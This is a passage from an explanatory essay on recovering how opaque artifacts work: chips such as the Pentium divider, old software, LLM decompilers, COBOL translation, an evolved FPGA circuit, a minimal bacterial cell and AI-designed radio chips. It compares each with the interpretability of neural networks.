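The silicon provides weaker evidence of how the mistake came about. Intel blamed a script that dropped a few entries when it transferred the table to the chip. Shirriff thinks the missing entries match a mathematical error too closely to have been lost in the transfer, and suspects that the "script" was the program that generated the table. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk a table from the older 486 chip to save space. But the 486 had no such table, and the Pentium's grid has eight empty rows that engineers trying to save space would have removed. An artifact's structure can therefore rule out some accounts of its origin without proving which of the others is true.

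The engineer Tim Coe had worked out the faulty entries in 1994 without opening a chip. He started from 23 numbers, found by another investigator, whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong. From their pattern he guessed that the chip divided in base four, and from the rarity of the errors he guessed that it used a particular kind of adder. He built a simulation on those guesses, and it made the same mistakes as the Pentium. He could work from behavior alone because he had designed similar circuits and knew how engineers usually build dividers. But he could not have found the 11 harmless gaps this way, because they cause no wrong answers and are visible only in the silicon.

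Intel's engineers repaired the table by putting 2 in all the unused entries, not just the five that were wrong. This gave assurance that no lookup could hit a wrongly empty entry, wherever the exact boundary lay. The new table was more regular and needed only 74 rows. Shirriff recovered the mechanism of one behavior in a processor with 3.1 million transistors. Another of the Pentium's famous bugs probably lies in the microcode, the chip's internal instructions, which he calls "too complex for me to analyze".

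### How people and programs make sense of a netlist

Few researchers have watched reverse engineers at work, because most experts work in government agencies or specialized firms. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) trained students for 14 weeks and then studied eight who had done especially well. Each student had to remove a hidden watermark, a pattern that identifies a design's owner, from an error-free netlist of 4,653 components. The students already had a paper describing how the watermark worked.

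All eight students succeeded, in 254 minutes on average. The fastest took 169 minutes and the slowest 398, while an expert with five years' experience took 162. On average, the students spent 12% of their time finding parts that might belong to the watermark, 58% checking which of them did, and 30% removing it. They kept switching between writing short programs to search the netlist and looking at individual components. Students with better working memory tended to finish sooner, but eight people are too few to establish a connection. The task was also narrow, since the researchers counted only 54 components as relevant and the students didn't have to explain the other 4,599.

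Language models can now do some of this work. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) gave models netlists stripped of all names and had them write equivalent compact code like a designer's. A separate program then tried to prove that the code behaves exactly like the netlist. Because a gate-by-gate copy would also pass this test, they counted a result as a success only if it also removed more than 60% of the netlist's basic logical operators.

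The same problem affects the test for understanding the mechanism of the whole, which requires a description from which a stranger could build an equivalent. A factory could clone a chip from its netlist, faults included, and anyone can copy a network's weights, without understanding how either works. So the stranger must also be able to understand the description. How much the description has been compressed is a rough measure of that. In a trial with a single circuit, a language model given barely compressed versions correctly answered 44% of questions about the circuit's behavior. Given versions with at least 40% of the operators removed, it answered 82% to 87% correctly, about as well as it did with the designer's own code.

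The models succeeded with 6 of 21 combinations of model and circuit when they received a whole netlist at once, and with 17 when Efe and colleagues first cut the netlists into pieces. The successful method kept together all the logic that determines the next contents of a group of related registers. In tests on two of the harder circuits, other ways of cutting failed even when the pieces were about the same size, so smaller pieces alone did not explain the improvement. The largest circuit that the final system recovered had 4,909 gates, and an earlier version once recovered one with 20,794, while large modern chips have billions of transistors.

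### What makes a chip recoverable

Engineers can rely on knowing what each standard cell does. Efe and colleagues tested what happens without this knowledge by giving false labels to the types of gate in a circuit with only 43 gates. After simulation had ruled out some readings of the circuit, 379 remained. A proof that the recovered code matches the netlist then holds only for the reading the engineer assumed. Researchers know every basic operation in a trained network exactly, but this helps them much less because neurons of identical design, unlike NAND gates, can respond to completely different things depending on their weights.

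A known instruction set also helps. Engineers studying the 6502 knew from its manual that it could add, so they could look for the part that did the adding. The closest thing a language model has to a manual is its training objective, predicting the next word, but that doesn't list the operations the model uses to do it. Small networks trained on a single known task, such as the one that learned clock arithmetic, are more like the 6502 in this respect.

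Designers follow conventions, and reverse engineers learn to recognize them. In the 12,000-gate chip, the Chipworks team found a 56-bit register. DES, a common encryption method, uses 56-bit keys, so the team watched that part of the simulation and saw it running DES. Training doesn't follow such conventions. A network may still arrive at a method that mathematicians already know, as the clock-arithmetic network did, but researchers can't count on recognizing the method a network learns. They can rely on conventions only for the parts that people designed, such as the arrangement of the layers.

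People also plan the layout of a chip, or at least the rules by which software arranges it. The 6502 handles the eight bits of a number in eight parallel strips, and its overflow logic lies by the strip for the top bit. This order helps but isn't essential, since Efe and colleagues' netlists gave no positions. A network has some order from layer to layer, because later layers work on the results of earlier ones. Within an ordinary layer, a neuron's position doesn't matter, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output the same.

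The most important condition is probably that many parts of a chip do one job each. The Pentium's table picks digits for division and does nothing else, so Shirriff could explain the bug without understanding the rest of the processor. This is the practical value of what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. Even a chip can be divided only so far, since the table's individual entries have no transistors of their own. But Efe and colleagues' experiments suggest that the registers designers put in chips are good places to divide them. Nobody put such dividing points into a language model, so researchers first have to find out whether it has any units that do a single job.

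Engineers begin to understand a chip from a complete wiring list, which can take weeks of work with acid, microscopes and tracing to produce. A network's owner has the equivalent as soon as training ends, without errors from dust or tracing. The owner is then about where the Visual6502 team was after six weeks, but has no instruction manual or blueprint to provide names for the parts.

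## How do programmers recover the workings of software nobody remembers?

Programmers who inherit an old program often start with more information than engineers who open up chips. Many have the source code, the text that earlier programmers wrote, with names for its parts and perhaps some comments. Others have only the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler translated from the source. Either way, the people who could explain the program may have retired decades ago, but the company that runs it still has to fix it, extend it or move it to newer machines.

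### Four terms for the work

Software engineers used to disagree about what "reverse engineering" meant. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross published a set of definitions in 1990, which the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* quotes. In paraphrase:

- Reverse engineering means analyzing a system to identify its components and how they relate, and describing it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction.
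- Restructuring changes the form of a system without changing its behavior or its level of abstraction. A programmer might split one tangled routine into several short ones.
- Redocumentation is restructuring for human readers. An example is a chart of which routines call which.
- Design recovery is the part of reverse engineering that adds knowledge from outside the system, along with deduction and educated guesses, to find abstractions that nobody could get from the system alone.

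Engineers who extract a wiring list from a chip are doing reverse engineering. They are also doing design recovery when they use their knowledge of how programmers represent negative numbers to identify a block of its gates as the overflow flag.

### Linking code to what it is for

In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster named the hardest part of this work. The concept assignment problem is to discover the human concepts behind a program and match each one to the code that implements it. In a reservation program, for example, the code only checks whether a requested item is free and, if so, records it against the customer. A programmer who understands the program can say that it reserves an airline seat.

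Suppose someone replaces every name in that code with a meaningless letter and deletes the comments. The remaining instructions check whether an entry in a table is zero and, if so, write a number there. The same instructions could book a seat, rent out a locker or assign a cemetery plot. An analyst could trace every path through the code and prove theorems about it without learning which of these it does, because that depends on what the numbers stand for outside the computer. Even a perfect analyzer would face this limit, so it is separate from the one set by Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs behave.

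Sorting and searching are easier to recognize because their steps define them almost completely, so software can find them by matching patterns. Biggerstaff and colleagues concluded that this kind of structural analysis is "necessary but insufficient", and that people do the rest by accumulating clues until they are confident enough.

They illustrated this with nine lines from a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a running program at chosen points called breakpoints. The lines declare variables with names like *brkpts*, *brkat* and *nbrkpts*, and blank lines separate them from the rest of the code. Anyone could guess from the spacing and similar names that the variables belong together. A reader who knows debuggers also knows that a debugger typically pauses a program by overwriting an instruction, so it has to store the original instruction and its location. That reader will look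 for a variable that holds each of these, and finding one makes it easier to identify the others.

Biggerstaff's team built a set of tools called DESIRE to help with this work, and several companies used it on programs of up to 220,000 lines. Users of the released tools had to do the guessing themselves, because a component that automated it remained a laboratory prototype.

### Naur's argument that programs die

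A program's authors don't need to solve the concept assignment problem, because they had the concepts first. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers' knowledge of their program is the main product of programming and that the code is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of their program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how to fit in a change that nobody planned for. Naur thought no documentation could fully convey these abilities.

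In Naur's main example, one group of programmers, group A, had written a good compiler for one language, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the full source code, ample written discussion of the design, and advice from group A in person. Even so, group B proposed several major changes that would have patched around the compiler's structure and ruined its simplicity. Group A spotted the trouble instantly each time and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made that structure useless.

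Naur therefore said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. The death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to revive the theory from documentation alone. He usually advised discarding the old program text and letting a new team solve the problem afresh.

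His evidence for such a strong claim is thin. He relied on two cases he had seen himself or heard about from participants, though he criticized advocates of programming methods for using such reports instead of controlled experiments. He also softened the claim almost at once, saying that new programmers would rarely start with no knowledge of the original theory. He warned that reviving the theory without such knowledge would be costly and might produce a different one.

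### Outsiders at work

Security researchers routinely attempt partial revivals when they search binaries for flaws or study malware, usually without source code, documentation or access to the original programmers. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) watched 16 of these researchers for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*. Eleven looked for vulnerabilities, four analyzed malware and one did both. All had at least three years' experience. Each chose a program they had recently reverse-engineered and repeated the work on a shared screen while answering questions. Three used practice programs because their real work was confidential. None had known anything about how their program was organized when they first started working on it.

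The researchers divided the process into three phases:

1. In the overview, 15 participants listed the program's strings (the pieces of text stored in it) and the system functions it calls. Seven ran the program to see what it does. One saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, then searched for its wording in the code, because the license check was probably nearby.
2. In sub-component scanning, they skimmed the promising parts for familiar patterns. One participant saw a list of well-known websites followed by attempts to connect to each, and recognized a check for an internet connection.
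3. In focused experimentation, they tested specific guesses. Thirteen ran the code under chosen conditions. One suspected that some malware used the encryption method Blowfish, so he downloaded a public version and ran both on a file of zeros to check whether the results matched.

Participants moved back and forth between the second and third phases, and 14 of them renamed variables as they worked out what the variables held. They also ignored most of each program. Some began with the largest functions. One avoided any function that the program called from 100 places, assuming that it was routine error checking. Nine sometimes read code line by line, but Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. One man was reading a short function closely when he noticed that it numbered things from 0 to 51 and used a variable named "hold". He realized that the numbers stood for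 a deck of cards in a poker game, and stopped reading.

The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, and the participants chose their own examples, so they are unlikely to have picked failures. Still, they were able to link code to concepts without help from the people who wrote it, because they already knew a great deal about what programs of that kind contain. The engineer who diagnosed the Pentium's division bug from wrong answers alone had a similar advantage, because he had designed dividers himself. Outsiders' knowledge of the field can apparently make up for the loss of much of what the original team knew.

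Programmers recover some parts of the theory Naur described better than others. They can often say what a piece of code corresponds to in the world and change it successfully. Five participants, for example, altered a binary to make it follow a path they wanted to study. But programmers often can't determine why a part is the way it is. Even a transistor-by-transistor reading of the Pentium's faulty table left several explanations of the mistake possible.

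### Recording behavior before changing it

Maintainers of old software can't always ignore what they don't understand, because a change in one place may break something elsewhere. Michael Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, describes a way to make changes safely. Unlike an ordinary test, which checks whether code gives the right answer, a characterization test records the answer it gives now, right or wrong, so that programmers will notice if a later change alters it. *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes his recipe. The programmer runs a piece of the code in a test, claims a result that is certain to be wrong, and reads the actual result from the failure message, then changes the test to expect that result and repeats with other inputs.

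In an invented example, an old billing program charges a late fee of 1.5% on overdue balances. A programmer first writes a test that checks whether the fee on $101.00 is zero. The test fails with a message that the program returned $1.52, so the programmer changes the expected value to $1.52 and then writes more tests.

| Overdue balance | Exact 1.5% | Fee charged | What the programmer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
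| $101.00 | $1.515 | $1.52 | Half a cent goes up |
| $103.00 | $1.545 | $1.55 | The program doesn't round halves to the nearest even cent, which would give $1.54 |
| $999.00 | $14.985 | $14.99 | The same rule holds for a larger bill |
| $1,000.60 | $15.009 | $15.00 | Here the program drops the fraction, though $15.01 is much nearer |
| $2,000.60 | $30.009 | $30.00 | It does so again |

The rule changes somewhere between the third and fourth balances. The program may drop fractions of a cent once the balance reaches $1,000, or once the exact fee reaches $15. No test at the present rate can tell these explanations apart, because 1.5% of $1,000 is $15. A test at a rate of 2% could, using a balance of $800.30. The exact fee would be $16.006, and the program would charge $16.01 under the first rule and $16.00 under the second.

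With the source code, the programmer can look for the line that compares something with 1,000 or 15. Finding it would settle how the program works, but not why someone wrote it that way. The company might have lost a lawsuit over large fees or made a promise to an important customer, or an employee might have made a mistake in 1983.

A programmer who "fixes" an odd rule may remove behavior that users depend on. Early in his career, Feathers removed what he took to be a bug, and users who had come to depend on it complained. He concluded that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification. He advises programmers to keep a test of odd behavior unless they have established that the behavior is a bug. Programmers often go further, leaving the odd code alone and adding new features around it.

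That is prudent for any single change, but over the years it damages the software. People ruined group B's compiler by adding code that worked around a structure they didn't understand. The tests also cover only the inputs someone tried, so the fee on a balance of $50,000 might follow yet another rule. Of the six kinds of understanding, the tests provide some prediction and make control safer, but they don't reveal the mechanism or the origin.

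### A network as a compiled program

A trained network is more like a binary than like source code, because it runs but contains no names. Olah worked out this comparison in detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of network research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

| Compiled program | Trained network |
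|---|---|
| The binary | The weights |
| The processor or other machine that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations |
| A variable, or its place in memory | A feature, or the neuron or direction that represents it |

A "direction" here is a particular combination of neurons' activations, for cases where no single neuron represents the feature.

Olah compared networks with ordinary programs to argue that networks can be understood. Both can receive too many different inputs for anyone to study the response to each. Reverse engineers can study a program's code instead, because it is a finite description that covers every input, and a network's weights are too. But researchers can't interpret a weight until they know what the activations on either side of it represent, just as a reader can't interpret *y = x + 5* without knowing what *x* and *y*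 stand for. Olah therefore thought that finding a network's variables was arguably the central task.

Olah ranked finding variables above finding modules, the parts that Herbert Simon thought people need to understand a complex system. Olah wrote that a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory had no coherent variables would be "terrifying". Programs seldom have this problem, because most bytes hold one thing. Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to work out how to divide the activations into units.

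Researchers can stop a network partway through a calculation, read its activations, change one and let it continue, much as Votipka's participants did with debuggers. But the inside of a network doesn't contain the stored text and calls to named functions that 15 of the 16 participants started with to guide their experiments. A language model's input and output are readable text, but researchers find only numbers between them.

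The comparison with trained networks fails when it comes to recovering intention. *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as a one-way process that discards names, data structures and other helpful detail, and many different source texts can produce the same binary. But an original text existed, and its author meant something by it, so a guess that a variable counts airline seats is right or wrong about what that person had in mind. Training doesn't start from a source text, so researchers have no such intention to recover. A trained network was also never alive in Naur's sense, which requires a team that has the program's theory.

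Labels for a network's parts can still be accurate. The wheel detectors in image networks respond to wheels, and researchers can check this by experiment. But two explanations may fit the evidence equally well, as with the late fee. A programmer might then settle the question by finding an old memo or a retired colleague, but a network researcher has to find another experiment. Researchers also can't assume that a network's variables match human concepts. Olah hesitated to define a feature as a property that people can put into words, because that would exclude features humans don't understand. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be divided, though he admitted that this definition was fuzzier.

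### Models that read old code

Language models have begun to do some of this recovery. Conventional decompilers, such as the US National Security Agency's Ghidra, turn a binary into rough text that resembles the programming language C. Where Ghidra can't determine something, it prints an obvious placeholder such as *undefined4*. Language models replace the placeholders with plausible names and types, and the result reads like something a person wrote. This is concept assignment by educated guess, as Biggerstaff's team recommended, but the guesses are now harder to recognize.

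Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often LLM decompilers are wrong by generating new inputs for each function and comparing the decompiled version's behavior with the original's. Among 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every test supplied with the standard benchmarks, 4.9% behaved differently on the new inputs. One such function locates a point in a grid whose columns are six units wide, except for a narrower last one. A model had merged the two widths into a single variable. None of the ten supplied tests reached the last column, so the decompiled version passed them all, but it matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs.

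Results were worse on 291 functions from real software libraries. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of them and matched the original on every input for 74%. After the model LLM4Decompile rewrote that output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. Across the systems tested, compiled functions that contained an invented name for a field, type or function failed to match the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The invented names may not be the cause, since they may be more common in harder functions. A system that made more cautious edits directly to Ghidra's text had accuracy close to Ghidra's.

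Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with known security flaws. In 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version no longer crashed on the input that exposed the flaw, so an analyst who relied on that version could conclude that the original was safe. All the tests used open models, some several years old, and the best commercial models may do better.

Much old business software isn't written in C, which adds a further difficulty. Kohli and colleagues had a model translate 50 C functions into five other languages, compiled them all, and asked an open model to recover the source. With one round of compiler error messages, 59% of the recovered C functions passed their tests. The figure was 11% for Fortran, a language from the 1950s, and 1% for Ada, from around 1980. Recovering these programs as C instead raised the figures to 29% for Fortran and 13% for Ada. In C++ and Rust, most failures were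 functions that compiled but took their inputs in the wrong form, so the model probably recovered more of the logic than those scores suggest.

Banks and governments often still have the source of their oldest systems, much of it in COBOL, a business language from 1959. They need to translate it into code that today's programmers can maintain. *SEDCoT* (2026) lists reasons why this is hard for models. Little COBOL code is public, so models have seen few examples, and COBOL's exact decimal arithmetic has no close match in many other languages. In the late fee example, a careless translation into Python would charge $1.54 on the $103.00 bill instead of $1.55, because Python's decimal arithmetic rounds halves to the nearest even digit by default.

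Companies already sell translation tools. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes one from IBM that lets developers convert a program piece by piece and compare the old and new versions. Experienced COBOL developers who tried the specialized model in *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found it useful for such work but still considered human oversight and knowledge of the wider system essential.

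*IRONPROOF* (2026) relies less on human judgment. Fixed rules translate the COBOL into Python, and a program called a solver then tries to prove that both versions always behave alike. If they don't, the solver produces an input on which they differ, and a language model can attempt a repair. The proof applies to the tool's own representation of the COBOL, so a mistake in that representation could go undetected. A successful proof still gives far better assurance than a handful of characterization tests. A company could use this method to move its billing program to Python and preserve the odd rule for amounts above $1,000 exactly, even if nobody knows why the rule is there.

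### New code that nobody has understood

Language models also write programs, which people can use without reading the code. By Naur's definition, such a program is dead from the start, since no programmer has its theory. Careful review can supply part of that theory. Kohli and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to help write the code for their study, and report that they reviewed all of it. Reviewers can confirm that each line does what it appears to do, but they have a harder time learning why the model used one approach rather than another. Outsiders also struggle to recover this part of the theory from old code.

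AI-written code is still much easier to study than a trained network. It is written in ordinary programming languages, with names, comments and separate routines, because models learned from code that people had written for one another. The request that produced it may also survive as a record of what someone wanted. But a request for a billing program may not specify how to handle fractions of a cent. If the model added a rule that drops them for amounts above $1,000, there is no lawsuit or promise behind the rule for a programmer to find.

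## What has been learned from evolved circuits and minimal cells?

Reverse engineers of chips and old software can usually assume that somebody designed the parts, but nobody designed the parts of some artifacts. A computer search found the wiring of one electronic circuit by trial and error. Biologists made a bacterium by removing genes from a naturally evolved one, and engineers have used machine learning to draw the metal shapes in radio chips. In all three cases, people could say what they wanted and test whether they had it, but they didn't work out the arrangement that achieved it.

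### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. His chip had 4,096 cells in a square grid, and each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbors. Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner, which takes 1,800 bits to configure.

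In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), the circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for another. The tones were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The task would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell on the chip in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, over 100,000 times as long.

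The search worked like this:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It kept the best string unchanged. It made 49 new ones by recombining high-scoring strings and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each.
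4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

An earlier version of Thompson's score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise the score and the search failed. He had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that copied its input to its output got zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, though stray spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson's whole run took two to three weeks, mostly because testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks.

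### Cells that no wire connected

Thompson already had a complete wiring list, since he could read the 1,800 bits. He traced every path that led to the output and ruled out about half of the cells and wires. Then he froze cells one by one at a constant 0 or 1, leaving each frozen if the circuit still worked. This is a kind of ablation, which means silencing a part to see what changes. Some cells had so little influence that freezing one made no detectable difference, but freezing several did. Thompson therefore had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare errors.

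Thompson found 32 cells that mattered, including some that had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of these in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Freezing another, in the bottom-right corner, severely damaged the circuit's performance, although nothing used its output. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

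The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones at each extreme. When he loaded the same design into another region of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

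Chip designers, including those of the 6502, work hard to prevent such effects. They normally let a signal loop back only at set moments, such as the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle at 0 or 1. Thompson's search had no such rule, so it could use anything the transistors did.

### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Layzell later analyzed the circuit. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram, monitored its internal signals and power consumption, simulated it, and rebuilt it from separate chips. They also searched back through the evolutionary run for the first ancestor that responded differently to each tone.

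The logic diagram has three parts, labelled A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, but a high input breaks all of them. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, whatever the other input is. A cascade of such gates fixes every signal in A and B within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

The input then stays high for 50 microseconds if the tone is 10 kHz, or 500 if it is 1 kHz. The circuit settles on the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling. It therefore distinguishes the tones by the length of the high pulse, even though none of its gates switch during that pulse. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the high pulse. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to observe from outside, but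 it detected none.

A clue came from the ancestor, whose output oscillated after each pulse at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Part A of the final circuit does something similar for about 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C convert the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion in simulation. The conversion depends on precise delays in the signals from A to B and C, and the unconnected cells all lie on or beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

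The researchers could not explain how the pulse's length affects the way part A starts to oscillate. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version ever distinguished the tones. They ruled out most possible explanations, including heat from the circuit itself, and guessed that an unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or drains during the pulse.

An engineer who wanted to use the circuit would also need to know whether it might work for months and then suddenly fail, which a five-second test can't reveal. Thompson and Layzell thought this highly unlikely, because every high pulse forces all the gates back into the same state. Their argument gives some assurance without fully explaining the mechanism, but some physical trace of the pulse's length survives the reset, and such traces might conceivably build up. However, the circuit also responded correctly to single, isolated pulses,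 which suggests that only the latest pulse matters.

Other evolved circuits have been just as hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and Jon Bird evolved a set of oscillators, and that even those that followed the rules often couldn't be explained afterwards. Thompson proposed making evolved circuits more dependable by scoring each candidate on about ten chips, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. But Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, written about 25 years after the experiment, found no mainstream use of evolved hardware. Engineers do use the differences between supposedly identical chips, which can identify a chip like a fingerprint.

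### A bacterium with few genes to spare

Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted a cell with only the genes it needed to grow in the laboratory. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and related animals. In 2010 they synthesized a copy of its 901-gene genome and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and reproduced using the new DNA. The resulting bacterium carries Feynman's saying about building and understanding in its DNA.

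The team first tried to design a smaller genome from what biologists already knew about the genes, but according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, that design didn't produce a living cell. The team then inserted pieces of DNA at random places in the genomes of many cells, disrupting the genes they landed in, and checked which cells kept growing. Of the 901 genes, 432 were dispensable, 240 never turned up disrupted in a surviving cell, and disrupting the others slowed growth to varying degrees.

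Even with this list, the team couldn't simply delete every dispensable gene, because when two genes do the same job, the cell can lose either one but not both. It took three rounds of designing, assembling and testing to get a cell that grew acceptably (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019, *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*). Removing genes took four years, according to Discover's *Minimal Cell Reveals How Little We Know About Fundamental Genetics*. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, appeared in 2016 with 473 genes, 438 of which code for proteins.

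The team had chosen every gene in the cell but couldn't say exactly what 149 of them did. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* reports that biologists knew something general about 84 of these genes, for instance that the protein sits in the cell's membrane, and nothing about the function of the other 65.

The new cell also grew slowly and in irregular shapes. The team fixed this by putting back 19 genes and removing two others. Some of the 19 had unknown functions too, so the team controlled the cell's shape without fully understanding how the genes produced it. The improved version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes and divides about every two hours.

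### Counting the unknown genes

JCVI, the Venter institute, later reported that the number of genes with unknown functions had fallen to 92 in JCVI-syn3A. The newest count, from August 2026, is for the original cell, JCVI-syn3.0. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) say that about 15% of its 438 proteins, or about 65, have unknown functions. They examined 56 proteins that had no useful description and found that 16 resemble known kinds of protein. These matches are predictions from computer comparisons and still need laboratory tests.

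The drop from 149 to about 65 makes progress look faster than it was, because the 149 included 84 genes whose functions biologists already knew in general terms. The fairer starting point is the 65 genes they knew nothing about. Mushegian and colleagues found that 50 to 60 genes still lacked even a predicted function before their study.

Biologists may also recognize what a protein resembles without knowing what it does. Five of the 16 look like enzymes that have lost the chemical groups they would need to work. One resembles a bacterial toxin with all four crucial groups changed, yet the cell can't live without its gene. Biologists test whether a gene is essential by disrupting it, but this sometimes disturbs neighboring genes too, so a cell can die even if it didn't need the protein. Mushegian and colleagues think this may explain why some of the puzzling genes seem essential, but not the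 toxin-like one.

Some biologists have made progress by starting from what a cell needs. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, recommended looking for functions "as an engineer would". The biologist asks what any cell must do, such as clear away damaged proteins, and then looks for genes that might do it, much as a reader who knows debuggers can find the variables in one. Danchin added in *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* (2021) that unrelated sequences can perform the same function, so a gene with an unfamiliar sequence may perform a known function.

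### Simulating the cell

Biologists can already predict a good deal about the cell despite these gaps. Breuer and colleagues modeled its metabolism with 338 chemical reactions, covering the products of 155 genes. The model calculates the reaction rates that give the fastest growth while the cell makes each substance as fast as it uses it up. To predict the effect of losing a gene, they removed its reactions and checked whether the model still predicted growth. Every gene whose removal stopped growth in the model was also necessary for survival or healthy growth in experiments. But only 79% of the covered genes were necessary in the model, compared with 92% in experiments, so the real cell uses some of them in ways the model leaves out.

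Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated a complete life cycle of JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions, including its metabolism, DNA copying and division. The simulation matched measurements such as the number of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Because chance affects each run, it also predicts how much daughter cells will differ. On average, the simulated cycle lasted within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes, according to Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. Each run needed up to six days on two graphics processors. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that 50 runs took about 15,000 processor-hours in total.

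The close match in timing is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about an untried case, because the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. The team also used placeholders for some genes of unknown function, according to Dr CLÉiRIGh (2026), in *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*. Nobody knows how the cell separates its two copies of the chromosome, so the programmers added an artificial force that pushes the copies apart. A follow-up paper, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, uses growth data from the 50 runs to simulate how protein complexes might separate them.

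A simulation can also reproduce a fact without explaining it. In the real cell, the chromosome spreads through the whole interior. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* points out that two earlier models showed this too, but only because their builders had placed the ribosomes first and fitted the DNA into all the remaining space. The study proposes that the electric charge of the cell's proteins, which those models omitted, causes the spread.

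### Radio chips with shapes nobody drew

Radio chips contain metal structures, such as filters and splitters, that direct signals between circuits and antennas. Engineers usually pick a regular shape from a set of templates and adjust its dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used a computer to search through arbitrary shapes for one with the required behavior. *Deep learning based inverse designed millimeter wave passives*, a related paper, argues that there is no reason to expect the conventional shapes to be close to the best possible.

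Such a search has to evaluate a huge number of shapes, and simulating the electromagnetic fields around each one is slow. The team therefore trained a neural network that, according to the software company MathWorks, takes a shape and the positions of its connections and predicts how signals will pass through it and radiate from it. An evolutionary algorithm proposes the shapes, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the method finds a design in minutes, whereas conventional algorithms may take weeks. The team had chips made in a standard factory process, and some performed better than existing designs.

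The results look like random patterns. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Thompson's circuit was hard to understand because of unknown physics. Here, physicists know the laws of electromagnetism and can calculate the fields around any shape, but people can't look at the shape and see why it works, which De Regt's test of intelligibility requires. Long study might still explain these designs, since Thompson's circuit looked just as hopeless before he and Layzell explained most of it.

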